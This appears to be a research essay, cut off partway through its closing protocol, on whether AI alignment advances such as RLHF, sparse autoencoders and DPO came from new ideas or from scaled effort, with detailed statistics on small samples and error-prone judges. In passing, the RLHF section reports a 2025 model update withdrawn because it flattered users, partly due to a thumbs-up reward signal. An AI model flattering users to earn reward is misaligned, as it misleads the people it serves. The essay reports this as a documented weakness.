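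The model recalled only 20.3% of the events it was allowed to know, so the share of later events that leaked is probably higher than the 0.6% it recalled. If it recalls leaked events as readily as permitted ones, about 3% of the later events leaked (0.6 divided by 20.3). The true share could be higher still, since a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents and is harder to recall. In a study of discovery, even one leaked physics textbook could spoil the result, and testing the model on wars and elections might not reveal that leak.

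Yakura and colleagues cite rediscovery as one reason to build such models, and Luo and colleagues mention a proposed test of whether an AI system could repeat Einstein's work from the knowledge of his time. Neither group reports that a model has rediscovered a later scientific result.

We can learn very little from that absence about how hard the results were to find. On fairly easy four-option school science questions, TypewriterLM answered 43% correctly and Talkie 56%. On a harder set, TypewriterLM got 28%, where guessing would give about 25%. A model at this level will fail to discover relativity whether it was nearly obvious in 1905 or thirty years ahead of its time.

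Suppose a weak model would produce an easy idea once in 1,000 attempts and a hard one once in 100,000. A single attempt would fail 99.9% of the time for the easy idea and 99.999% for the hard one, so one failure is almost no evidence about which kind of idea it was. With 3,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 95% for the easy idea and 3% for the hard one, so the result would be very informative. But someone would then have to find the right answer among the 3,000, and a person who recognized it because they know modern physics would be using hindsight again. Whoever selects the answer would have to use only evidence available at the time.

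A model's failure to make a discovery would be more informative if the experimenters first showed what the model could do. They could start with modest discoveries that several people made independently soon after the cutoff, and move on to famous ones only if the model made some of those. Talkie also has a modern twin, which has the same design and used the same amount of training compute, according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. If the twin can't follow the argument for a discovery it has read about, it is pointless to ask why Talkie didn't make that discovery.

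Studying alignment advances would require models with much later cutoffs, since most of these advances are less than ten years old. Luo and colleagues cite several families of models that economists built to test financial forecasts, with a separate cutoff for each year between 2000 and 2024. The largest model has 4 billion parameters, so it would probably fail to come up with most alignment ideas, even the easy ones.

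## How would three alignment advances be classified?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), sparse autoencoders and direct preference optimization are good test cases for the methods because their histories are well documented. RLHF grew out of years of similar research, sparse autoencoders came from neuroscience, and direct preference optimization began with a few lines of algebra.

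This section classifies an advance as "idea" if people already had the means to make it but nobody had stated what to try, and as "effort" if the idea was available but the work, tools or money were missing. The idea and the means may also both have been missing, or the evidence may be too thin to decide. Since the answer depends on how one describes the advance, the initial classifications cover only what the best-known early papers demonstrated.

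### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs from an AI system and choose the better one. Developers train a neural network called a reward model to predict these choices, then train the system by trial and error to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this method to train simulated robots and players of Atari games. It works for behavior that people can recognize but can't demonstrate or define with a formula. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

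Christiano and colleagues credited earlier work for their approach. They cited more than a dozen papers on learning from people's preferences, and wrote that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as two papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. Their formula for predicting choices comes from a 1952 statistics paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. They described their main contribution as making the approach work with deep neural networks on much harder tasks. Akrour's group had studied problems with at most four degrees of freedom and relied on hand-chosen features. The robots in the 2017 paper had dozens of degrees of freedom, and the Atari-playing systems used no hand-chosen features.

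The idea date is therefore 2012 at the latest. The feasible date is less clear. Deep networks first learned to play these Atari games in 2013, but Christiano and colleagues used training algorithms from 2015 and 2016. Their demonstration in June 2017 came one to four years after it became feasible and at least five years after the idea.

Getting the method to work was harder than paying for it. An Atari experiment needed about $25 of computing and five hours of comparisons, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Using people's judgments directly as the reward would have taken far too many hours of human time, and the reward model cut the feedback needed about a thousandfold. People also had to keep giving feedback throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and their rallies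 never ended.

Other people found the result hard to repeat even with the paper to follow. Matthew Rahtz, a programmer who reproduced it, wrote in 2018 that he had planned for three months and needed about eight. The work mostly took his own time, but he also spent around $850 on computing, as much as 34 of the original Atari runs cost.

OpenAI researchers applied RLHF to the style of short texts in 2019 and to summaries in 2020. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then used it to make GPT-3 follow customers' instructions, calling the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' outputs. They preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

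RLHF was still in wide use in 2025, increasingly alongside reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek-R1, released that January, combined the two. The method's main weakness had become familiar by then. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much, and partly blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

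### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard for researchers to tell what the model is computing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A possible explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

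A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these combinations, which researchers call features. It turns a vector *x* of the model's internal activity into a list *c* of feature strengths, usually much longer than *x*, and then rebuilds the vector as *x̂*. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁.

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt vector. The second is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a constant α, and it pushes most of the strengths to zero. If the method works, the few features that remain active each correspond to something a person can name.

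The neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field published the underlying technique, sparse coding, in 1996 and 1997 as a model of how the brain's visual cortex might represent images. Other researchers later applied it to numerical representations of words. In 2021 Olshausen, Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied it to a transformer, but they looked for fewer features than the model had dimensions. In 2022 Anthropic researchers proposed sparse coding as one of three possible responses to superposition.

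Later that year, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (*Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, 2022) tested the autoencoder on artificial data whose true features they knew. To their "slight surprise", this very simple method recovered the features. Their results on a small language model were incomplete, and they published early so that others could build on them.

Two fuller demonstrations followed within weeks of each other in 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues) appeared in September, and Bricken and colleagues published theirs in October. The two groups did not arrive at the idea independently. Lee Sharkey was an author of the September paper, and Trenton Bricken had commented on a draft of Sharkey's earlier report and repeated its test on artificial data. Bricken's team at Anthropic was already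 exploring sparse coding as one of several approaches, but it credited Sharkey's group with concentrating on the autoencoder.

The two groups reported very different amounts of effort. Cunningham and colleagues trained each autoencoder on 5 to 50 million samples in less than an hour on one graphics chip. They had GPT-4 describe each feature, then checked whether GPT-3.5 could use the description to predict where the feature would be active. The descriptions worked better for the autoencoders' features than for those from other methods, though the advantage nearly disappeared in the model's last layer. The autoencoder also lost information. Replacing one layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

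Bricken and colleagues, a team of 24, used 8 billion samples from a model with a single layer. They had first spent a lot of time trying to build models without superposition, but neurons in those models still responded to unrelated things. They also never found a single satisfactory measure of whether an autoencoder was working. They wrote in their statement of contributions that it is hard to convey "just how much work" Bricken and Adly Templeton put into adjusting the algorithms and settings. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, repeated the main results on another one-layer model and released his code, but didn't say what resources this took.

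In 2024 researchers applied the method to commercial models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and found features for deception, the Golden Gate Bridge and security flaws in code. A month later, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) reported a 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4. They trained the autoencoder on 40 billion tokens, the short pieces of text a model processes.

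Serious doubts about sparse autoencoders followed. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reported that the features autoencoders found in transformers with random parameters, which had learned nothing, were about as interpretable as those found in trained ones. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave the method lower priority, after simpler techniques did better at detecting harmful requests. Research has continued, however. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) still describes sparse autoencoders as a scalable method, and *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) presents an attempt to make them more reliable. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey from October, cites attempts to use them to remove knowledge from models and to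 make models refuse requests.

### Direct preference optimization

RLHF requires developers to train a reward model and then run reinforcement learning, which can be unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single, ordinary training loss could replace both stages.

Let *p*₀(*y*) be the probability that the starting model gives answer *y* to some prompt, and *r*(*y*) the reward for that answer. RLHF looks for a new model *p* that earns high rewards without moving too far from *p*₀, and a constant β sets how strongly the training discourages such movement. Earlier researchers had already worked out the best possible *p*:

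p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here *Z* is a sum over every possible answer, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can calculate it in practice, because there are far too many possible answers. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation around to express the reward in terms of the model:

r(y) = β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z.

In Bradley and Terry's formula, the probability that a person prefers answer *a* to answer *b* depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both rewards contain the same term β log *Z*, so it cancels:

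r(a) − r(b) = β log(p(a)/p₀(a)) − β log(p(b)/p₀(b)).

Everything on the right is easy to calculate. If *d* is this difference, the predicted probability that a person prefers *a* is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), and training minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability for the choices people made. For example, if β is 1 and the new model is twice as likely as the old one to give answer *a* and half as likely to give answer *b*, then *d* is log 4 and the predicted probability is 80%. If people did choose *a*, training raises this probability.

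Direct preference optimization (DPO) appeared in May 2023, but all its ingredients existed by 2019. The formula for the best model follows work from 2007 and 2019, the choice formula dates from 1952, and OpenAI had applied RLHF to language models by 2019. One of the DPO paper's experiments used GPT-2, also from 2019. A competent researcher could therefore have derived and tested DPO about four years earlier. The idea date and the demonstration date are the same because the derivation and the experiments were published together.

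According to the DPO paper, Archit Sharma started the discussion of alternatives to the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, Rafael Rafailov derived the new loss, and Eric Mitchell wrote the first program and ran the first tests. They used models with up to 6 billion parameters and did almost no tuning, but didn't report their total compute. In GPT-4's evaluations, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for RLHF's. People chose DPO's summaries over RLHF's 58% of the time.

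By March 2025 there was enough follow-up work on DPO for a survey. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with making training much simpler and more stable. The Allen Institute for AI used DPO in Olmo 3, released in November 2025, as a stage between training the model to imitate good answers and reinforcement learning. By then DPO was used alongside reinforcement learning as often as in place of it.

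### Where the methods disagree

| Advance | Rivals | Papers and dates | Researchers' accounts | Cost of repeating | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF for robots and games (2017) | Undetermined | Effort | Effort | Effort | Undetermined |
| Sparse autoencoders for small language models (2023) | Effort | Idea | Both | Idea | Both |
| DPO (2023) | Undetermined | Idea | Idea | Undetermined | Idea |

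For RLHF, three methods point to effort and the other two are inconclusive. No other group is known to have been about to publish the same result in 2017, but that is weak evidence. The experiments removed parts of the method, such as the continuing feedback, but didn't compare the whole method with an older one at different amounts of compute. No such comparison is possible for backflips, because an agent without any reward has nothing to learn from, however much compute it uses.

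RLHF is still better classified as a product of effort, though there is a good argument that it came from an idea, because "do what Akrour did, but with deep networks" doesn't tell a researcher enough to succeed. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips of one or two seconds, while Akrour's group had used whole performances. Christiano's group collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long. Without short clips and continuing feedback, the method might have needed too much human time for hard tasks. But Christiano's group says that early experiments had shown them which changes to the basic algorithm helped, so effort seems to have produced many of the missing ideas.

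The methods give the most different results for sparse autoencoders, mainly because they measure from different starting points. Two groups finished within weeks of each other, so losing either one would have caused little delay. But both groups knew of Sharkey's report long before they finished, so the timing is better evidence of how quickly people could do the remaining work than of how soon someone else would have had the idea. The dates cover a longer period, starting in 2019, when GPT-2 became public. An hour on one chip would have been affordable then, so the field apparently went three years without anybody proposing to look for more features than the model had dimensions.

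The researchers' accounts differ because they worked on different parts of the problem. Sharkey and colleagues were surprised that such a simple method worked at all, while Bricken and colleagues emphasized scale and long hours of adjustment. The experiments support both accounts. When Cunningham and colleagues removed the penalty that keeps most features at zero, they could no longer change the model's behavior with small, precise edits. Bricken and colleagues found that features became clearer with more data.

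The verdict based on the replication cost ratio is the weakest in the table. In a side project, Nanda repeated work that had taken a large team many months, which suggests a low ratio and so favors crediting the idea. But he didn't have to repeat the failed attempt to build models without superposition, or most of the search for good settings.

A defender of effort could also dispute the dates. Sparse coding had been in print for 25 years, and one of its inventors had tried it on a transformer in 2021, so the field already had the idea. It lacked a practical way to check thousands of features until GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and made automatic checking possible. If the advance only became feasible then, there was no delay to explain. It is hard to say which account is right, because people could have checked a few hundred features by hand in 2019, and that might have been enough to convince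 others, so the safest single classification is "both".

The finding about random transformers means the advance may have been smaller than it appeared. If an untrained network gets scores similar to a trained one's, the scores are poor evidence that the autoencoder has found what the trained model learned. The editing experiments don't depend on these scores, so the finding doesn't weaken that part of the 2023 demonstration.

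DPO is the clearest of the three cases. Its dates, its experiments and the paper's description of its "key insight" all point to an idea rather than scaled effort. Comparing the effort of repeating the work with the original effort doesn't help, because a second team would need much the same training runs as the first, and nobody recorded how long the derivation took. Counting only the training runs would give a misleading ratio near 100%, as with the chemist whose unusual compound worked on the first test.

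The best argument against "idea" comes from rival methods published in the same month. Yao Zhao and colleagues at Google published SLiC-HF, another way to train language models on preferences without reinforcement learning, though with a different loss. Joey Hejna and Dorsa Sadigh, who like Rafailov were at Stanford, published a method that avoids a separate reward model in robotics. ChatGPT had made RLHF famous six months earlier, so many more people were looking for a simpler version. Perhaps the idea was easy to find and hardly anyone had looked for it between 2019 and 2022, in which case only a small amount of search effort was missing. The dates can't rule this out, since they show how long an idea was absent but not how many people were trying to find it.

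DPO's experimental advantage also depends on how well the researchers ran RLHF. They tested another group's RLHF dialogue model and could not get it to beat a smaller model without that training. Shusheng Xu and colleagues found in 2024 that carefully tuned RLHF could outperform DPO. If so, DPO is valuable mainly because it saves the labor of tuning. It would still count as an idea, but more engineering could have partly replaced it.

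### How redefining the advance changes the verdict

Each advance also has earlier and later versions that someone could reasonably call the real one. Applying only the evidence from dates gives these results:

| Description of the advance | Idea date | Demonstration date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a goal from people's preferences in simple tasks | 2011–12 | 2011–12 | Idea |
| RLHF for robots and games | 2012 | 2017 | Effort |
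| RLHF for a useful language model | 2017 | 2022 | Effort |
| Sparse coding of images | 1996 | 1996 | Idea |
| Sparse autoencoders for small language models | 2022 | 2023 | Idea |
| Sparse autoencoders for commercial models | 2023 | 2024 | Effort |
| The DPO loss, tested on modest models | 2023 | 2023 | Idea |
| DPO in a leading open model, Llama 3 | 2023 | 2024 | Effort |

Early versions of an advance tend to be classified as "idea" and late ones as "effort". This partly follows from counting an early version as a separate advance, since anyone working on a later version then already has its idea. People can therefore get every date right and still choose the versions that suit their argument, using first statements to argue that alignment depends on insight or first products to argue for more engineers.

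Even the classification of the first statement of preference learning is open to challenge. Akrour, Wilson, Sugiyama and their colleagues published related methods in 2011 and 2012, and W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had trained agents from human feedback by 2009. Because several groups were working on similar problems, ordinary research would probably have produced the idea soon even if any one of them had worked on something else.

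The case for attributing InstructGPT, the first useful language model, to scaled effort looks strong. Ouyang and colleagues called their work "a direct application of RLHF". According to *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, Geoffrey Irving remembered that the team had struggled to get language models to follow instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". The essay describes the progress from toy tasks to InstructGPT as impressive engineering.

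How much effort InstructGPT took depends on whether the training of GPT-3 is included. Training the largest InstructGPT model took about 65 petaflop/s-days (one is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day), which added less than 2% to the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Someone who treats GPT-3 as already available will see a method that made a huge difference with little compute, and may credit the idea, while someone who includes GPT-3 will see an advance that needed one of the most expensive training runs of its time.

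The team also needed at least one new idea. RLHF made the models worse at some standard language tests, and penalizing them more strongly for moving away from the starting model never fully solved this. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into RLHF training greatly reduced the problem, which more training of the same kind might not have done.

People also disagree about whether RLHF was essential to the products that followed. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. *What just happened?* rejects this because people preferred the small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. But that GPT-3 had no training on human examples, so the comparison can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of imitation. Ouyang and colleagues ran a better test, comparing InstructGPT with a version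 trained only to imitate. InstructGPT won 73% of the time. RLHF clearly improved the answers, but a chatbot trained only to imitate might still have attracted millions of users.

Scaling sparse autoencoders to commercial models seems to have benefited from ideas as well as effort. The case for effort is that Bricken's team had predicted that progress would depend on a difficult engineering problem, and that Anthropic and OpenAI then published large versions within a month of each other. But size alone brought diminishing returns. In Templeton and colleagues' experiments, 35% of the features in the 4-million-feature autoencoder were dead (never active in a sample of 10 million tokens), compared with 65% in the 34-million-feature one. Eight times as many features therefore produced only about 4.3 times as many live ones. Gao and colleagues reported few dead features even in their largest autoencoder,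 after changing the training method and adopting a 2013 technique that fixes how many features can be active at once. The old technique and the new training adjustments apparently saved much of the compute that would otherwise have gone into dead features.

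## How much can a small set of classified advances show?

RLHF was classified as "effort", sparse autoencoders as "both" and DPO as "idea", so these three cases can't show how alignment usually progresses. Suppose a historian instead classifies ten alignment advances and decides that ideas drove seven and effort drove three. The numbers are invented, but ten is a realistic length for a list in such a young field. The historian might want to conclude that about 70% of alignment advances come from ideas.

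### Ten cases leave a wide range

Even if all ten classifications are right, a different ten advances might have split differently between ideas and scale. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true shares that fit the count reasonably well. The 95% means that the method should produce a range containing the true share in about 95 of every 100 studies.

The textbook 95% interval for a share is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed share and *n* is the number of cases. For seven idea-driven advances out of ten, it runs from 42% to 98%. If all ten were idea-driven, the interval would have zero width, even though ten cases can't establish the share with certainty. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the formula on simulated data and found that even with 100 cases, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. *Comparing Confidence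 Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (Hofer and Held, 2022) reports that there are more than 55 alternatives. Both papers recommend the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every share as equally likely.

The Wilson interval, from 1927, considers every possible true share and keeps those that would put the observed share within 1.96 standard errors. Its ends are

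(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

The terms that contain *z*² pull the midpoint of the interval toward 50%, and they shrink as the number of cases grows. For seven out of ten, the interval runs from about 40% to 89%, and the Bayesian interval is almost the same. The historian's count is therefore consistent with a field where most advances come from effort, and with one where nearly nine in ten come from ideas.

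To get within 10 percentage points either way, the historian would need about

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96

independent cases. The two 0.5s stand for an even split, which is the hardest share to pin down. If the true share is near 70%, about 81 cases would be enough. Halving the margin to 5 points takes four times as many cases.

If the historian's ten advances are every important advance the field has made, a statement about the field's past has no sampling error. *Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval* (2021) adapts the interval to finite lists. But a funder wants to know about advances that nobody has made yet, and for that purpose the ten are a small, non-random sample.

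### Correcting for mistaken verdicts

Some of the ten verdicts are probably wrong. Suppose judges recognize 80% of idea-driven advances and 80% of effort-driven ones. They will then call an advance idea-driven in 80% of the cases where it was and 20% of the cases where it wasn't. If the true share is *t*, the share they report will be, on average,

0.8*t* + 0.2(1 − *t*) = 0.2 + 0.6*t*.

Setting this equal to 0.7 and solving for *t* gives (0.7 − 0.2)/0.6, or 83%. The corrected share is higher because errors that are equally common in both directions pull the observed share toward 50%. Applying the same correction to the ends of the Wilson interval gives 33% and 115%, and since a share can't exceed 100%, the range becomes 33% to 100%.

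Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade answers. The corrected share depends heavily on the assumed accuracy. Suppose a good story sways judges toward ideas, so that they classify about 95% of idea-driven advances correctly but only 65% of effort-driven ones. Their average accuracy is still 80%, but the corrected share is (0.7 − 0.35)/0.6, or 58%. If judges classify only 60% of each kind correctly, the corrected share is 150%, which is impossible, and changing a single verdict would move it by 50 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns more generally that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is for judges who do only slightly better than guessing.

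The judges' 80% accuracy must also be estimated. Lee and colleagues do this by testing the judges on cases with known answers, and their interval includes the uncertainty from that test. If the judges got eight out of ten known cases of each kind right, the historian's range would widen again, to about 21–100%.

Nobody knows the correct classifications for alignment advances. The historian could test judges on cases with unusually good evidence, such as a method that someone has since rebuilt with the tools of an earlier decade. But those cases are probably easier than the rest, so the test would overstate the judges' accuracy. Reporting the corrected share for several plausible levels of judge accuracy is more honest.

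### Why agreement is not accuracy

Without an answer key, researchers usually ask two people to classify the same cases and report how often they agree. Suppose two raters each call seven of the ten advances idea-driven, and they agree on eight: six as idea and two as effort. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If each rater handed out seven "idea" labels and three "effort" labels at random, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58% of cases. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they filled:

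(0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Even 0.52 is very uncertain with ten cases, where a rough 95% interval runs from about 0 to 1. *Dementia service readiness in Pakistan* did not calculate kappa because its 36 ratings were too few for a stable value.

Kappa also depends on how common each label is. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compare two sets of 100 cases, with raters agreeing on 85 in each. Kappa is 0.70 when the labels are about equally common and 0.32 when most cases get the same label. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* points out that raters may agree that most cases belong to one class because they have correctly recognized this, yet they get no credit for this in kappa. Shankar and Bangdiwala's preferred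 measure would give the historian's raters 0.69. A study should therefore publish the whole table of verdicts, which takes up little space for ten cases.

No measure of agreement can show that raters are right, because they can make the same mistakes. If two raters each classify 80% of advances correctly and agree on 80%, they are both right about 70% and both wrong about 10%, so one in eight of their shared verdicts is wrong. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be wrong about only 4% of advances, but they would agree on only 68%. If they made exactly the same mistakes, they would always agree and still be wrong about 20% of advances.

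Alignment researchers are likely to make the same mistakes because they all know which methods succeeded, so hindsight bias can skew their ratings in the same direction. Adding raters with the same background mostly repeats those mistakes.

Language models have this problem too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, converts *n* correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

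*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. People disagreed about some of the items, so part of the shortfall may reflect doubtful answers in the key. This offers little reassurance here, because what caused an advance is also debatable. Better models may not help. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

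### Related advances count for less

The advances themselves can also be related. A historian might reach 20 cases by taking four advances from each of five research programs. The four share people, tools and assumptions, so knowing how one came about helps to predict the others. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* defines the within-group correlation as the share of all variation that lies between groups. If it is 0.5 for these programs, Kish's formula applies again, this time within each program:

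20 / (1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5) = 20 / 2.5 = 8.

The 20 advances contain about as much information as 8 independent ones, which is fewer than the historian started with. If 14 of the 20 were idea-driven, the Wilson interval would be roughly 37% to 90%, compared with 48% to 85% for 20 independent cases. If the judges were right 80% of the time, the interval would widen to 28% to 100%. These ranges are approximate because Bowyer and colleagues found that standard adjustments for grouped data are also unreliable in small samples.

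Classifying more advances from the same five programs would hardly help. Even 100 from each, or 500 in total, would be equivalent to fewer than 10 independent advances. To reach the equivalent of 96 independent advances with four from each program, the historian would need 240 advances from 60 programs, and alignment research may not have had 60 distinct programs.

The correlation could also be negative. Suppose every program begins with an idea-driven advance and continues with three that mostly took effort, as the successive versions of RLHF, sparse autoencoders and DPO seemed to. Counting all four advances gives ideas a share of 25%, counting only the first gives 100%, and counting only the latest gives 0%. Each result would look very precise because the share would be the same in every program.

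### Who made the list

In 1976 Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published a study of the research behind ten major advances in treating heart and lung disease. They were worried that Project Hindsight would turn funders against basic research. They reported that 62% of the key articles behind these advances were basic research. Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies and concluded that the original was "not repeatable, reliable or valid".

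Comroe and Dripps asked 40 physicians to name important advances and another 40 to 50 specialists to vote on them. Grant and colleagues could not find out how the pair chose these people or counted the votes. Comroe and Dripps also sent 42 of their tables of relevant papers to outside reviewers, who picked an average of 8.4 key articles per table, compared with the pair's 6.7. They didn't report how often the reviewers picked the same articles or classified them the same way.

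Grant's group sent a survey to 1,758 healthcare providers, and 45% replied, but its list of advances had two flaws. Incubators and temperature control appeared separately, although they were nearly the same thing. An office error also put steroids for pregnant women on the list twice, which may have helped them finish third. The group then studied the top three advances and two more that it chose after talking to its sponsors.

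The group also couldn't find a workable limit on what counted as essential knowledge. Doctors had known about the steroids for some time, but used them widely only after a statistical analysis combined the earlier trials, so the history of the treatment seemed to include the history of statistics. Using citations instead, the group classed between 2% and 21% of the research behind its five advances as basic. The difference from Comroe and Dripps's 62% doesn't prove that they were wrong, because the field, the definition and the method had all changed, but it does show that such a percentage means little without the rules that produced it.

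An alignment historian who asks colleagues to name breakthroughs will have similar problems. People who believe in insight tend to remember insights, and surprising stories are easier to remember than gradual improvements. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes a search for sudden jumps in technology that began with about ninety suggestions, many from social media, personal contacts and an offer of a reward. Because people were deliberately suggesting jumps, the set was heavily skewed toward large ones. AI Impacts (2015) therefore offers the results only as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are.

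Leaving out failures distorts conclusions about causes as well as frequencies. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes tested the arguments of three well-regarded studies on cases chosen without regard to the outcome, and the conclusions changed each time. Suppose all seven idea-driven advances came from small, independent teams. That would be no reason to fund such teams if most of the failed projects also came from them.

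Even a complete and unbiased list of past advances could be a poor guide to the future, and a confidence interval would not account for this. If research labor becomes much cheaper, researchers will probably finish the problems that need only labor first, so the remaining ones will depend more on ideas than past advances did. If the field instead settles on a few methods that mainly need scaling, future advances could depend less on ideas.

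### What a few cases can do

A single well-documented counterexample can refute a universal claim, such as the claim that more effort never produces an alignment advance without a new idea, but several doubtful ones may not. Suppose ideas drove all ten of the historian's advances and the judges are right 80% of the time, with independent errors. They would still call three or more of the advances effort-driven 32% of the time. Spending a year on the strongest of those cases would be a better way to refute the claim than adding ten more quick verdicts.

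Case studies can also show how something happened. Collins's small sample of laser builders was enough to show that a simple idea can be hard to repeat without personal contact. *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) disputes the common view that one can't generalize from a single case and that case studies are useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses. Flyvbjerg is right that a case can test a hypothesis, especially one that makes a definite prediction about the case. But showing that a mechanism exists doesn't show how common it is, and the historian's 70% is a claim about frequency.

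Social scientists use the term "process tracing" for the detailed testing of explanations within a case. They often compare two explanations with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one explanation is true than if the other is. Suppose a historian starts with even odds that an advance came from an idea or from scaled effort, then finds that all the tools for it had existed for four years. If that finding is four times as likely under the idea explanation, the odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If laboratory notes then show that the first serious attempt worked, and this is three times as likely under the idea explanation, the odds become 12 to 1, or 92%. Multiplying the Bayes factors is correct only if the second piece of evidence doesn't overlap with the first. For example, interviews with two people who heard the same story from the same source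 should count as about one piece of evidence.

The factors of four and three are themselves judgments. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) proposes relying on the amount of evidence for each explanation instead. Researchers can still give extra weight to a decisive piece of evidence and see how much the result changes. For research advances, counting evidence could favor effort, because a good idea may be recorded in only one line of a notebook, far less than the invoices and log files from months of failed runs.

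### Probabilities in place of labels

Labeling each advance "idea" or "effort" discards how confident the historian is in each verdict. Suppose each of the seven advances labeled "idea" has a 60% probability of being idea-driven, and each of the three labeled "effort" has a 10% probability. The expected number of idea-driven advances is then 7 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.1 = 4.5, or 45%. If the probabilities were 95% and 40%, the expected number would be 7.85, or about 79%. The historian who has to choose labels would report seven out of ten in both cases.

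Labels are quick to assign and easy to compare, while a probability of 60% sounds more precise than it is. Like labels, probabilities need checking against known answers, because judges may be right about only half of the cases to which they give 80%.

A probability such as "60% idea" can also be ambiguous. It might mean that the judge is 60% sure the idea was what was missing, or that the idea deserves 60% of the credit. The second reading has no clear meaning when idea and effort are complements. It would be better to ask judges to estimate, as ranges, how much later the advance would have come without the idea and how much later with half the effort. A judge might answer two to ten years for the first and three to nine months for the second. An advance that needed both would get two long delays, so judges would not have to force it into either class.

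### A protocol to fix in advance

Most of the choices above can change the result, so a careful team would make them before anyone sees a verdict, and publish them:

1. State the question, including whether it concerns past advances or future ones. Define an advance narrowly enough that two people would give it the same date.
2. Take the cases from a list that someone compiled for another purpose, such as all the projects a funder supported in certain years. Include the failures and choose at random. Record which program each case belongs to, and decide whether a program counts once or several times.
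3. Write down what evidence would favor each verdict, with worked examples, and set a limit on how far back to trace earlier work.
4. Choose raters from different backgrounds, including some outside alignment. Give them the evidence from before each result without the result itself, where this is possible, and collect their estimates before they talk to each other.
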